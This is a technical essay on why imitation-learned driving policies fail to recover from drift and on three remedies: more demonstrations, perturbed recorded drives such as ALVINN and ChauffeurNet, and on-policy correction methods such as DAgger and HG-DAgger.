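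To find the cause, the group replayed the inputs from these drives with the yaw-rate history set to zero. The planned path then stayed within about 2 degrees of straight, even when the car in the live run had drifted 5 to 10 degrees off its lane. The group concluded that the model was following its own earlier turning and ruled out a configuration bug.

The replay is good evidence that the history bent the path, but it does not show that removing the history would bring the car back. If "straight" means straight ahead of the car, a car already pointing 5 degrees away from its lane would still leave the lane, though it would not turn any further. The group has yet to run the closed-loop test with the history zeroed. It also plans to train with a shorter history, or with noise or random gaps in it.

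This is a small sample of five scenes and one early model, but it shows that a collision count can miss failures, since four of the five cars drove off the road without hitting anything. It also shows that a model can leave its route even when the map it is given marks its lane.

### When the route does the steering

Other systems rely heavily on the route input to recover. Many policies in CARLA receive target points, positions on the planned route that mark where the car should go next. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), found that leading systems returned to their lanes largely because they steered towards these points. Such recoveries can be mistaken for a learned ability to correct an offset from sensor data alone.

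Geometry explains why this succeeds. Suppose the car is y metres to one side of its lane and the policy steers straight at a target point in mid-lane, a distance d ahead. If the point keeps moving ahead with the car, the offset shrinks at a rate of about vy/d, where v is the car's speed. At 20 m/s with a point 40 m ahead, v/d is 0.5 per second, the same as the correction rate k in the half-degree example. The target point therefore supplies the missing −ky term, even where the demonstrations contain no recoveries.

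If an error in the map or in the car's estimated position shifts every target point on the route a metre to the right, the car also settles a metre to the right. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that policies with this bias will steer towards a target point even when it lies off the road.

Sparse target points cause trouble on bends even when every point is correct. On a curve with a radius of 50 m, a straight line to a point 30 m further along the lane passes about 2.2 m inside the lane's centre. A 3.5 m lane extends only 1.75 m either side of its centre, so the middle of a car following that line would leave the lane. With a point 10 m ahead, the offset would be only 25 cm. A summary in KE:SAI's *Talks* lists sparse target points among the weaknesses that LEAD addressed. Denser points, combined with an expert program that reacts only to what the policy can see, sharply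 reduced infractions. Because LEAD made both changes, that result does not isolate the effect of the denser points.

If the map and the car's position are accurate, steering towards the route is a sensible way to correct an offset, as Kieto's lane-centre points suggest. But it weakens one argument for demonstrations, because a policy that uses target points and returns to its lane in CARLA without any recovery data may have learned little more from the recordings than to aim at the next point.

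### A training recipe against both shortcuts

KE:SAI, the research group behind LEAD and the work on hidden biases, designed its recipe to prevent the policy from using the two shortcuts until it has learned something better. The policy has 68 million parameters. Its inputs are the front-camera images from the present and one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead. Training used about 1,800 hours of public driving data and took less than a day on a single eight-processor machine.

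Training runs in three stages, each starting from the weights of the last:

- In pretraining, the network learns to map the scene and locate objects, with neither the car's speed nor any target points.
- In midtraining, a planner learns to drive. It now receives the speed, but still no target points.
- In posttraining, the visual network stays fixed while the planner learns to use target points. Training removes each point with a probability of 91%, so all three are missing in about 75% of examples.

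The last figure follows from 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.75. Because the points are usually absent, the planner must still drive from the image and can use the points mainly to choose between options such as the branches of a fork. In the group's experiments, adding the points late worked better than supplying them from the start when both approaches used the same amount of computing.

KE:SAI also credits two other choices. The second camera image lets the planner estimate movement in the scene while relying less on its own speed. This carries some risk, because Wen and colleagues found copying even in policies that saw only two successive observations, but the recipe leaves out the long yaw-rate history that made AutoE2E fail.

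The other choice is to use a diffusion planner instead of one that minimises average distance. At a fork without target points, the human might have gone either way, and the averaging planner may choose a path between the two. A diffusion planner can learn both paths and commit to one. This clearly helps at forks, but its effect on drift is harder to predict. Few drivers correct a 10 cm offset, so an averaging planner will learn a weak correction, while a planner that commits to the most common behaviour may not correct the offset at all.

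KE:SAI reports that its policy performs on a par with the best published policies trained only by imitation, across six benchmarks and with the same weights on each. In AlpaSim it outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which trained on 80,000 hours of selected driving, more than forty times as much as KE:SAI's policy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of data quantity, because the models differ in many other ways and KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes. The group published its recipe and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones, so others can check which choices mattered. A higher benchmark score alone does not show that the policy corrects an offset better, because a car can also gain points by braking earlier or choosing the right turn.

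### Which part of the case survives

The claim that better imitation means fewer failures is well supported. Waymo's models improved in closed loop as they grew, although their inputs included the past motion that makes copying possible. Supporters can fairly add that AutoE2E trained only 1.45 million of its 79.9 million parameters and kept its camera network frozen, so a stronger model might have relied more on its view of the road. KE:SAI's results suggest that imitation alone can achieve a lot if developers choose the inputs carefully and introduce them in the right order.

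The claim that enough demonstrations will produce recovery is much weaker. Copying and target-point steering both predict recorded driving well, so lower loss doesn't show that a policy has stopped using them. The remedies that helped changed what the policy could see or what its training rewarded, and Codevilla's larger data sets made one shortcut worse. Demonstrations can probably teach a car to correct the small offsets that people correct every day, provided the policy learns to detect them from the road.

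Collecting more demonstrations would add few examples of larger departures. Ten times Waymo's recordings would contain about thirty hours of metre-wide excursions, up from an estimated three, in nearly 4.5 million hours of driving. Collecting more data is also an inefficient way to improve a policy. According to a talk summarised by KE:SAI, further training by reinforcement learning in re-simulated dangerous scenes matched the improvement from 14 times more pre-training data.

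## The view that recovery can be taught by perturbing recorded drives

Careful drivers seldom stray far from the middle of the lane, but a developer can make off-path examples even from a recording in which the driver never strayed. The software takes a recorded moment, virtually moves or turns the car (a change researchers call a perturbation), and works out what the sensors would have registered from the new position. It then replaces the driver's steering with steering that leads back to the path. One good drive can yield as many of these examples as the developer has time to compute, without anyone having to drive badly. In the half-degree example, the recording contained little information about the correction rate k, but with perturbation the developer sets k through the steering labels.

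This view has more direct experimental support than the view that more demonstrations are enough. In ChauffeurNet's test, a network trained by plain imitation recovered from none of 20 displaced starts, while the same network recovered from at least half of them after training on perturbed drives. It is less clear how closely perturbed drives resemble the situations that a policy's own errors create.

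### The geometry of one label

Suppose a driver is steering straight ahead at 20 m/s on a straight road. Software shifts the camera view so that the car appears half a metre to the left of its actual position. "Straight ahead" is now the wrong label, because it would keep the car half a metre to the left of the driver's path.

The developer first chooses a time τ within which the car should be back on the recorded path and pointing along it. If τ is two seconds, the car covers a distance d of 40 m. The simplest curve that starts half a metre out, parallel to the path, and ends on the path, again parallel to it, is a cubic:

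y(x) = y₀ × (1 − 3(x/d)² + 2(x/d)³)

Here x is the distance along the road and y₀ is the initial offset. The steering label is the curvature at the start, 6y₀/d², or 0.0019 per metre. This is a right-hand turn with a radius of about 530 m, which an ordinary car makes by turning its front wheels 0.3 degrees. On a bend, the software adds this correction to the curvature the driver was already steering.

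A policy trained on such labels never follows one curve to its end, because each new image starts a new two-second curve. If it reproduces the labels for every offset and heading, its sideways motion obeys

d²y/dt² = −(6/τ²) × y − (4/τ) × dy/dt

The first term steers the car towards the path. The second, which comes from labels for views in which the car points the wrong way, straightens the car as it approaches. When τ is two seconds, about a fifth of the offset remains after two seconds and 3% after three, and the car overshoots by only about 1%. Without the second term, the car would keep weaving from side to side, so developers usually rotate the car as well as shift it.

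Shortening τ from two seconds to one raises the initial sideways acceleration of the half-metre correction from 0.75 m/s² to 3 m/s², which passengers would feel as a swerve. The developer has to choose how firm the correction is, because the recording doesn't show how firm it should be.

### Shifted images, side cameras and added noise

The idea is nearly as old as driving with neural networks. In the 1989 paper *ALVINN*, Pomerleau warned that his van-steering network needed examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake. At that stage he trained it on 1,200 artificial images showing the road from many positions, each labelled with the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 m ahead.

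Drawing those scenes took about six hours of computing, and more complicated roads would have needed a far more elaborate generator. By 1990 real images had replaced the drawn scenes. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a person drove the van at about 4 mph while software made 14 extra copies of each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 m and rotated by up to 6 degrees. The correct steering for each copy was whatever would take the van from that position to the point the driver had been steering towards. After about five minutes of this, the network could drive at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a 1991 version that used seven fixed shifts to each side, in steps of 25 cm. It moved the bottom of the image further than the top, because nearby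 ground shifts more in the image than distant ground.

Shifted copies of an image teach a network how to react to being out of place, but not which landmark to steer by. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, Pomerleau's network learned to steer mainly by the ditch, and it swerved from side to side when it drove back with the ditch on its left. The shifted copies did not correct this because shifting an image moves the ditch along with the road.

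Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, took some of the shifted views from real cameras. NVIDIA's recording car had three cameras behind the windscreen, and the left and right ones showed roughly what the centre camera would have seen from further over. Software created the other shifts, and all the rotations, by warping the image from the nearest camera. The team drew the sizes of the shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation it had measured in human drivers, and set the steering labels to bring the car back on course in two seconds.

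After training on less than a hundred hours of recordings, the network steered the car for about 98% of a typical trip in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as Bojarski and colleagues assumed in their simulator, that is one takeover every five minutes. They did not report results for a network trained without the shifted images, so the 98% figure doesn't show how much those images contributed.

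A related method disturbs the drive as it is being recorded. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes DART (Laskey and colleagues, 2017) as adding disturbances to the expert's actions during a demonstration. These push the system into states that a learner's errors might produce, and the recording captures how the expert recovers. A 2018 driving system by Codevilla, Müller and colleagues also added noise to the expert's controls.

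The images and corrections in such recordings are real, and the noise spreads the demonstrations over surrounding states, which should help according to the stability theory. But the expert has to be present and the car actually leaves its path, which is hard to justify in traffic. The method also doesn't help a company that already has thousands of hours of undisturbed driving recorded.

### ChauffeurNet and the value of invented crashes

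ChauffeurNet, the 2018 Waymo system whose developers found 30 million examples insufficient for plain cloning, used a top-down drawing of the scene as its network's input. A separate perception system produced the drawing from sensor data. It covered the surrounding 80 by 80 metres and showed the road, the route, the traffic lights and a box for each road user. From this drawing, the network predicted the car's position at ten points over the next two seconds. The software could show the scene from a displaced position simply by redrawing it, which avoided the problem of altering photographs.

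Bansal and colleagues kept the start and end of a recorded trajectory fixed and moved the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre, both along and across the road. They also changed its heading there by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth curve through the start, the altered midpoint and the end. They discarded curves that bent too sharply for a car, which presumably eliminated many of the extreme headings. In training, they weighted perturbed examples a tenth as much as real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

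The team deliberately kept perturbed trajectories that hit another car or left the road, and added losses to penalise them. The collision loss measures how far the predicted car overlaps with other road users:

collision loss = (1/WH) × Σ B(x, y) × O(x, y)

The sum runs over the W × H pixels of the drawing. B is the predicted likelihood that the car will cover a pixel, and O is 1 where another road user is and 0 elsewhere. The loss for leaving the road has the same form, with O marking the pixels off the road. On ordinary recordings, these losses soon stop helping the network learn, because once its predictions are close to the human's path, the predicted car doesn't overlap other road users or leave the road. The invented crashes keep the losses useful throughout training because they include such overlaps.

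They also create a conflict, since the imitation loss rewards the network for copying a path that the collision loss penalises. The team tried halving the weight of the imitation loss and, separately, dropping that loss for a random half of the examples.

To see which ingredients mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained five versions and started each one 20 times on the approach to a bend, with different speeds, offsets and heading errors. The results were:

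- The plain clone recovered in none of the 20 cases.
- Adding perturbed drives, with no other change, was enough for the slower half of the cases. The version that also had the extra losses, but kept imitation at full weight, handled those cases too.
- Both versions that reduced the weight of imitation recovered in every case, including the faster ones.

The second result is the strongest support for this view, because that version differs from the plain clone only in its use of perturbed drives. The clone followed straight and curved lanes well when it started in the right place, and its training hid the car's past positions in half the examples to discourage copying, but it had never learned what to do from anywhere else. Bansal and colleagues believe the reduced-imitation versions did better at speed because those versions gave more emphasis to the added losses, though the team did not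 test that explanation separately.

The test was small, covering twenty variations on one kind of bend, and perturbation did not solve every problem. When a parked car partly blocked the street, all versions but one hit it about half the time. The exception, which was trained without imitation on half its examples, hit it in 10% of cases. That version also drove a real car, although the team did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

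### Rendered views and computed paths back

A policy that drives from camera images needs a realistic image from each displaced position. Neural reconstruction can now supply these images by learning a 3D model of a recorded street from sensor data and rendering it from new viewpoints. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to about 100,000 recorded scenes from nuPlan, a large public driving data set.

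For each scene, the software picks a different four-second path for the car from a library of human trajectories. The new end point can be up to 2 m to the side of the recorded one and up to 20 m ahead or behind, with the heading up to 20 degrees off. The software rejects paths that would make the car collide or leave the road. Simulated traffic responds to the car using a simple car-following rule. A program called a pseudo-expert then computes the next four seconds of driving from the new end point. This computed driving becomes the label, and the reconstruction supplies the camera images.

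Tian and colleagues compared two pseudo-experts. The first searches 103,288 recorded human paths for the path that best fits the car's current motion and leads to where the human driver ended up. It produced 147,000 usable scenes. The second, PDM-Closed, is a rule-based planner that uses the true positions of everything in the simulation and does not have to rejoin the human's path. It produced 237,000.

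The team trained three kinds of policy on real and simulated scenes together and tested them on navhard, a set of difficult scenes. The navhard score runs from 0 to 100 and combines penalties for collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and running red lights with marks for progress, lane keeping and comfort. LTF, which outputs a single path, rose from 24.4 to 30.2. DiffusionDrive, a diffusion planner, rose from 27.5 to 32.6. GTRS-Dense, which scores many candidate paths, rose from 38.3 to 46.9 in its smaller version and from 41.9 to 48.0 in its larger one. PDM-Closed, which has access to true positions, scored 51.3.

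Recovery accounts for only part of these driving scores. On the rendered half of the test, which is meant to present unfamiliar situations, the lane-keeping score rose from 47.9 to 58.3 for LTF and from 46.4 to 60.8 for DiffusionDrive, and both caused fewer collisions. But LTF's score for staying on the road fell from 69.0 to 66.9, and DiffusionDrive's barely changed. GTRS-Dense improved on this measure, from 88.6 to 92.7 in its smaller version. The extra scenes therefore helped the policies hold a lane, but for two of the three policies they did not reduce how often the car left the road, which is the failure that matters most once a car has drifted.

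In the main navhard results, labels from the rule-based planner gave every policy a higher overall score than labels that led back to the human's path. The human-path labels did better only when there were few simulated scenes, as with one version of GTRS-Dense. Tian and colleagues attribute the planner's lead to variety, since labels that lead back to the human's path end in the same place for every perturbation of a scene, while the planner produces different ways to continue. In traffic, the recorded path may also no longer be the best one to return to after the car has spent four seconds off it.

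That variety helps some policies more than others. LTF's score levelled off and began to fall once there were as many simulated scenes as real ones, whereas DiffusionDrive's kept rising roughly linearly. This is probably because several good paths may now start from nearly the same scene, which could lead LTF to average them, as it might at a fork in the road.

The gain GTRS-Dense got from simulated scenes did not noticeably shrink when the team increased the real data from 10,000 scenes to 100,000 and the simulated data in proportion. This suggests that a policy learns different things from real and perturbed drives, though 100,000 scenes is a small dataset compared with Waymo's 447,000 hours.

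### Leaving the first part of the return open

A label that specifies the whole path back trains the policy to follow one route, even though a gentler or sharper return might be just as good. Park and Lee avoid choosing a single route with PARS (Perturbation-Augmented Recovery Supervision). They tested it on 51 simulated robot manipulation tasks, none of which involved driving, but the policies predict a sequence of H future actions, as a path planner does.

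PARS adds a random error to the robot's reading of its own position, then compares only the later part of the predicted sequence with the demonstration:

loss = ℓ(f(o), a) + λ × ℓ(f(õ) from step H_r on, a from step H_r on)

Here o is the original observation, õ the perturbed one, f the policy's prediction, a the demonstrated sequence, and λ the weight of the added term. The first H_r steps after a perturbation have no target, so the policy can return to the demonstrated path in any way during those steps. Adding noise to the input while keeping the whole original target would mostly teach the policy to ignore the error.

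Park and Lee report that PARS raised average success across the tasks without new demonstrations or expert queries. They also derive conditions under which the free steps stay close to demonstrated motion and within the robot's speed and acceleration limits. These conditions require small perturbations and a policy whose output changes gradually, and they include no check for obstacles.

The PARS method would transfer most easily to a policy like Kieto's, which receives its lane position as numbers. PARS alters the robot's reading of its own position but does not change its observation of its surroundings. A camera-based policy would also need a shifted or rendered image, because a car's camera view changes when the car moves sideways.

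### Whether the way back is safe

A computed return path can lead the car into another road user. If the software shifts a car half a metre to the left in its lane while a motorcycle is passing on the right, a label that brings the car back within two seconds steers it towards the motorcycle. NVIDIA's labels depended only on the car's position and heading, which was reasonable for following a lane but would be inadequate in dense traffic.

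ChauffeurNet dealt with this through its collision loss, and SimScale through filtering. Tian and colleagues kept a computed path only if it earned full marks on every part of the driving score except progress, where it needed at least half. They also tested whether surrounding traffic should react to the displaced car. The smaller GTRS-Dense scored 43.7 with 141,000 scenes in which other vehicles repeated their recorded motion, and 44.4 with 120,000 scenes in which they reacted. The larger version showed the same pattern.

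Filtering answers most of the objection but creates a gap in the training data. If the pseudo-expert cannot find an acceptable way out of a scene, the filter removes that scene, so the policy trains on fewer of the cases in which recovery is hardest. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their rule-based planner fails in extreme cases and that their traffic model limits variety.

### Whether the policy can spot the perturbation

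An altered image may contain clues that a real one does not, and a policy could learn to steer by them. NVIDIA's warp, for example, produces an error that is easy to calculate. It treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. If the camera is 1.4 m above the road and the software shifts the view sideways by half a metre, the foot of a lamppost moves across the image by the right amount, but points higher up the post move less, and the point at the horizon does not move at all. The part of the post below the horizon therefore leans by about 20 degrees (arctan 0.5/1.4), however far away the post is. In a real photograph taken half a metre to the side, the post would be upright.

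A network could learn to steer by the lean that the warp gives to upright objects such as lampposts. This lean would predict the label on every warped image but be useless on the road, where lampposts don't lean. Bojarski and colleagues mention distortions of cars, poles, trees and buildings but did not find them a serious problem in training. Their simulator could not have exposed such a shortcut, since it produced its test images with the same warp. The road drives are better evidence that the network did not rely on the lean, because a network that did would soon have left its lane.

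Modern reconstructions reproduce upright objects correctly but have other flaws, such as blur and flicker. Tian and colleagues discarded reconstructions that fell below a threshold of similarity to real photographs, then trained on some of the rejects as a test. GTRS-Dense scored 0.1 to 1.6 points lower with the rejects than with the same number of better images, but still higher than with no simulated scenes.

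Part of the navhard test also uses rendered images, so a policy may improve there just by getting used to their appearance. The gains on real images are more convincing. They ranged from 0.8 to 5.3 points in the real half of navhard and from 0.8 to 2.9 in navtest, a broader set of real scenes. But those images come from the human driver's path, so SimScale's tests never combine a displaced car with real images, as happens when a policy drifts on the road.

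The car's recent motion can also reveal the perturbation. SimScale gives the policy the swerve as its motion history, and a car that moves 2 m sideways in four seconds drifts at 0.5 m/s on average. In the half-degree example, the drift was only 0.17 m/s. A policy could learn to correct after a fast swerve and still miss a slow drift. None of these experiments shows a policy doing this, but the Grand Theft Auto comparison that de Haan and colleagues reproduced gives some reason for concern, because that policy still relied on its past positions after training with perturbations.

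### Whether the perturbations match the policy's mistakes

The developer chooses the range of perturbations before seeing where the policy goes wrong, and the choices have varied widely.

| Work | Sideways shift | Change of heading | Source of the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomerleau (1990) | up to 1.25 m | up to 6° | the point the driver was steering towards |
| Pomerleau (1991) | up to 1.75 m | none | the driver's steering, adjusted for the shift |
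| Bojarski and colleagues | bell curve, twice the human spread | bell curve, twice the human spread | a return within two seconds |
| Bansal and colleagues | up to 0.5 m | up to 60° | a smooth curve to the recorded end point |
| Tian and colleagues | up to 2 m | up to 20° | a matching human path or a rule-based planner |

Even a modest range of perturbations adds a lot of coverage. Doubling the human spread of 19 cm makes frames a metre off centre about 32 times rarer than frames at the centre, rather than a million times rarer. In Spencer and colleagues' terms, this moves many departures from the hard regime into the Goldilocks regime. Most of these ranges also easily cover the 4-degree rotations that made current models fail at junctions.

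But some of a policy's mistakes don't involve position or heading. If a car is in the right place but fails to pull away at a green light, training on sideways shifts won't teach it to move. Errors can also form sequences that random perturbations are unlikely to reproduce, such as a late turn followed by hard braking. If the range of perturbations is too wide, a network of limited size may use capacity on situations it will never meet. ChauffeurNet gave perturbed examples a low weight to guard against a similar problem.

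A natural response is to create new examples where the policy itself fails. In *ADAPS*, Li, Wolinski and Lin (2019) run a policy in a 3D simulator until it has an accident, then recreate the accident in a second simulator. There, a planning program finds the last moment when the car could still have avoided the collision and computes many safe paths from the moments before it. The policy trains on these paths and drives again. Tian and colleagues suggest a similar approach for SimScale, whose perturbations follow fixed rules. Trained planners would repeatedly explore the simulator and collect recovery data.

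## The view that the policy must drive and then be corrected

Perturbing recorded drives requires a developer to guess where a policy will go wrong. The alternative is to let the policy drive, see where it ends up, and collect the right action for those situations. Researchers call such data on-policy. Supporters of this view argue that corrective labels have to be collected this way because only a policy's own driving shows which mistakes it makes.

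The theory behind the view is strong, and recent simulator experiments support it for steering. The main difficulty is getting the labels, because people label badly when they don't control the car, and programs that read the simulator's state often use information the policy doesn't have.

### Why the labels should follow the policy

Two networks trained on the same recordings can fail in different places. One may cut corners while the other follows seams in the tarmac, and retraining either may replace its old mistakes with new ones. A fixed range of perturbations can't adapt to these changes.

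On-policy data also counters the copycat problem. The copying policy in the earlier yaw-rate example made errors twenty times as large when it was driving as it did on recorded data. If an expert labels frames from that drive, the label for a frame where the car is turning on a straight road is to stop turning. Training on these labels penalises copying, while training on more recordings of human driving might never do so.

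### The DAgger procedure

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the standard method for collecting such labels. Ross and colleagues proposed it along with the uTe bound. It works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these labelled situations to all the earlier data.
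5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation, which may not be the newest. The procedure also lets the expert make some of the driving decisions in place of the policy, with a probability β that shrinks each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the data with situations a better one would never reach.

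Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A linear controller steered from a 25-by-19-pixel image, and a person supplied the labels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled frames. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person drove nearly the same lap each time. The DAgger policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen. The test covered only one track at a fixed speed, but it shows that on-policy data can remove a failure that the same amount of extra demonstration data does not reduce.

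The guarantee requires far more rounds, on the order of u × T, which is 48,000 for the one-minute drive with u = 40. The theory therefore explains why the method should work, but it's a poor guide to how much driving a developer needs.

### Two rounds on a straight road

The car from the half-degree example is travelling at 20 m/s with a cloned policy that has learned no correction. The expert is a program that follows the two-second return rule from the discussion of perturbations. The rule gives a sideways acceleration of −1.5y − 2w, where y is the offset from the lane centre in metres and w is the sideways speed in metres per second.

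In the first round, the clone starts at the lane centre, heading half a degree to the left. It never corrects, so after ten seconds it is 1.7 m left of the centre. The expert labels one frame per second with a rightward acceleration, from 0.6 m/s² in the first frame to 3.0 m/s² in the last.

The car's heading is the same in all ten frames, so a network can fit the labels closely by steering on offset alone. The best such fit is about 1.8 m/s² per metre of offset, which is within 0.3 m/s² of the label in every frame. It also agrees with the original recording, in which a car in the middle of the lane drives straight.

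In the second round, the new policy drives from the same start and stays within 13 cm of the centre. Then a gust leaves the car a metre to the left, parallel to the lane. The policy steers back towards the centre but does nothing to straighten the car as it approaches. The car crosses the centre after 1.2 seconds, pointing nearly 4 degrees to the right, and 1.2 seconds later it is a metre to the right of the centre. It will keep swinging from side to side, so it has not recovered.

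The expert labels this drive too. As the car crosses the centre, the policy outputs zero, while the expert's label is 2.7 m/s² to the left. A policy that steers on offset alone cannot fit that label, so the policy has to learn to use heading in the next round of training. If the retrained policy reproduces the expert's rule, the car returns to the centre with almost no overshoot.

The first round of training created the weaving. Someone designing perturbations could have prevented it by rotating the car as well as shifting it, but would have had to think of that before training.

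### When the expert's steering wheel does nothing

The expert in that example was a formula. A human expert would have to watch the car drift while turning a steering wheel that has no effect on it. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that this produces poor labels because people steer by feedback, turning the wheel a little, seeing how the car responds and adjusting. If the car doesn't respond, a driver can't tell whether they have steered enough.

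Carrying out the person's commands some of the time may not help, because control then switches at random between the person and the policy. The car seems to the person to respond late, which tends to make people over-correct, and the over-corrections go into the data as expert labels.

In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the policy drives until a person judges that the car is in danger. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. HG-DAgger adds only the steering from these recoveries to the training data, and the person can feel the car respond while steering.

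Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and plain cloning on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 m. The policy received its position and the distances to obstacles as numbers, not images. All three methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the HG-DAgger policy improved faster and more steadily. The DAgger policy became erratic in the later rounds, as the person's share of control shrank, and the team suspects that perceived lag degraded the labels.

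The team also trained and tested policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy had one of each, and the HG-DAgger policy had neither. However, the reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre. A policy that leaves the road once per kilometre on average would still complete more than a third of one-kilometre drives without leaving it. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further testing. They also warn that the method is unsuitable wherever a person can't spot danger and react quickly, which limits its use at speed.

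The same experiments produced a possible warning signal that the policy was more likely to crash. The policy was a group of networks, and the team used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. They set a threshold from the uncertainty recorded when the person took over, then started the simulated car near obstacles, up to 6 m from the middle of the road and up to 15 degrees off the road's direction. Starts above the threshold led to 12 times as many collisions per metre as starts below it.

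### What a person teaches by not intervening

Recording only the recoveries leaves out part of what the person knows. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out that a policy could copy every recovery perfectly and still not learn to avoid needing them. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, also uses the stretches in which the person leaves the policy alone.

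The policy gives each possible manoeuvre a cost Q and picks the cheapest. Training tries to satisfy three conditions:

- While the person lets the policy drive, Q should stay below a threshold B, because the driving was good enough.
- Just before a takeover, Q should be above B.
- During a recovery, the manoeuvre the person chose should cost less than any alternative.

The team tested Expert Intervention Learning on a car one-tenth of full size that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. In simulation, the method needed fewer expert labels than HG-DAgger, DAgger or cloning to reach the same quality. On the real model car, HG-DAgger needed fewer labels to get round a sharp right turn without collisions, 223 compared with 311 for Expert Intervention Learning. Cloning still hit things after 1,680 labels. But the HG-DAgger policy wove from side to side, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217 compared with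 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human. It had learned to drive that way because most of its new data consisted of sharp recoveries.

When to intervene also matters. In simulation, an expert who took over too readily kept the policy from making mistakes it could learn from, while one who waited too long gave it almost nothing to learn from. *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), an extended version of the work, adds a test on a simulated racing game with an expert program that judged similar situations inconsistently. Both intervention methods learned quickly at first, then stopped improving at a level set by the expert's inconsistency. A fleet with hundreds of safety drivers could run into the same limit, because each driver has a different idea of danger.

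### Teachers that see too much

A program doesn't tire or need to feel the car respond, and in a simulator it can read the exact position of every vehicle. Such a privileged expert can label any situation the policy reaches, as often as the developer likes. Ross and colleagues used one to teach a policy to play Super Mario Bros. Chen, Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to driving in *Learning by Cheating* (2019). They first trained a driver that could read CARLA's true state, then used it to teach a policy that received only camera images.

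The weakness is that the privileged expert reacts to things the student can't see. Suppose one parked van in twenty hides a pedestrian who is about to step out. The expert brakes at 6 m/s² for that van and drives normally past the other nineteen. All twenty look alike to the student, so if it is trained to minimise squared error, it learns to brake at 0.3 m/s² beside every van, which is too gentle to avoid hitting the pedestrian. A sensible driver who couldn't see behind the vans would slow down for all of them, but the expert never demonstrates that. More rounds of DAgger would only add more contradictory labels.

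In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) call this difference between what the expert and the student can observe the "imitation gap". Citing earlier work, they note that DAgger-style methods can cope with the gap when the student can succeed while still behaving like the expert, which it can't do in the case of the vans.

To measure the effect in driving, the team trained cloned policies on about 153,000 nine-second recordings of human driving and restricted what some of them could see. With a full view, the cloned policy collided in 22.2% of test drives and left the road in 7.8%. With a view limited to a cone reaching 4 m, it collided in 25.2% and left the road in 8.3%. With a circular view of the same radius, it collided in 24.3%, more often than with the full view, but left the road slightly less often, in 7.2%.

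These differences are surprisingly small for a car that can see only 4 m. Adding a penalty for collisions and road departures made the policies safer, cutting departures with the circular view from 7.2% to 4.3%. Grislain and colleagues take this as evidence of an imitation gap. But the penalty also helped the policy with the full view. Training applied the penalty to the policies' own drives, while the cloning part used recorded drives. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from on-policy training.

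LEAD, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, addressed the problem by limiting its CARLA expert to what the student can see. In the example above, that expert would have to slow down for every van. But LEAD still trained the student only by cloning the expert.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) combines an aligned expert of this kind with on-policy labels. A trained CARLA policy called SimLingo drives, and an expert with a matching field of view corrects it. The paper reports consistent gains, largest on long routes and in unfamiliar conditions. The method changes several things at once, so those gains don't show how much the matching view contributed.

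### Situations with no good correction

On-policy data also includes situations from which the car cannot recover. If a car is half a second from a wall at 20 m/s, no labeled action would prevent the crash, and training on such a case uses capacity that the policy needs elsewhere. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) raises this objection, noting that the situations a policy reaches differ in how recoverable they are and can give noisy correction signals.

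*RoG-DAgger* deals with this by calling on the expert only where a solution seems to exist. It also simulates the expert's proposed manoeuvre before adding it to the data. This short simulation assumes that other road users won't react to the car, so the check can approve a correction that would fail in real traffic or reject one that would have worked. The method also needs CARLA to simulate what happens after each mistake, so a developer can't apply it directly to recorded drives.

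### Corrections drawn from recorded drives

Companies have far more recordings than simulated towns, so several recent methods derive the correction from the human's recorded path. *RoaD* (2025), by Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, uses the policy's own drives as new demonstrations. Because the policy might drift if left alone, the method guides each drive towards good behaviour, using the human's path as a reference. The policy then trains on the guided drive as if an expert had driven it.

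*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* describes an earlier way to provide such guidance in simulated traffic. At each step, the software takes the policy's K most likely next moves and carries out the one that ends closest to the recorded path. Suppose a car is 60 cm left of that path, and its three most likely moves would put it at 70, 60 and 45 cm. The software picks the last one, and the policy learns to move back toward the path from 60 cm. The method needs no outside expert, but it cannot bring the car back if all the likely moves lead further from the path.

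NVIDIA claims in its summary of *RoaD* that the method needs orders of magnitude less data than reinforcement learning. But a policy guided to stay close to the human's path may never reach the situations it would get into alone, and those situations are the reason for letting it drive.

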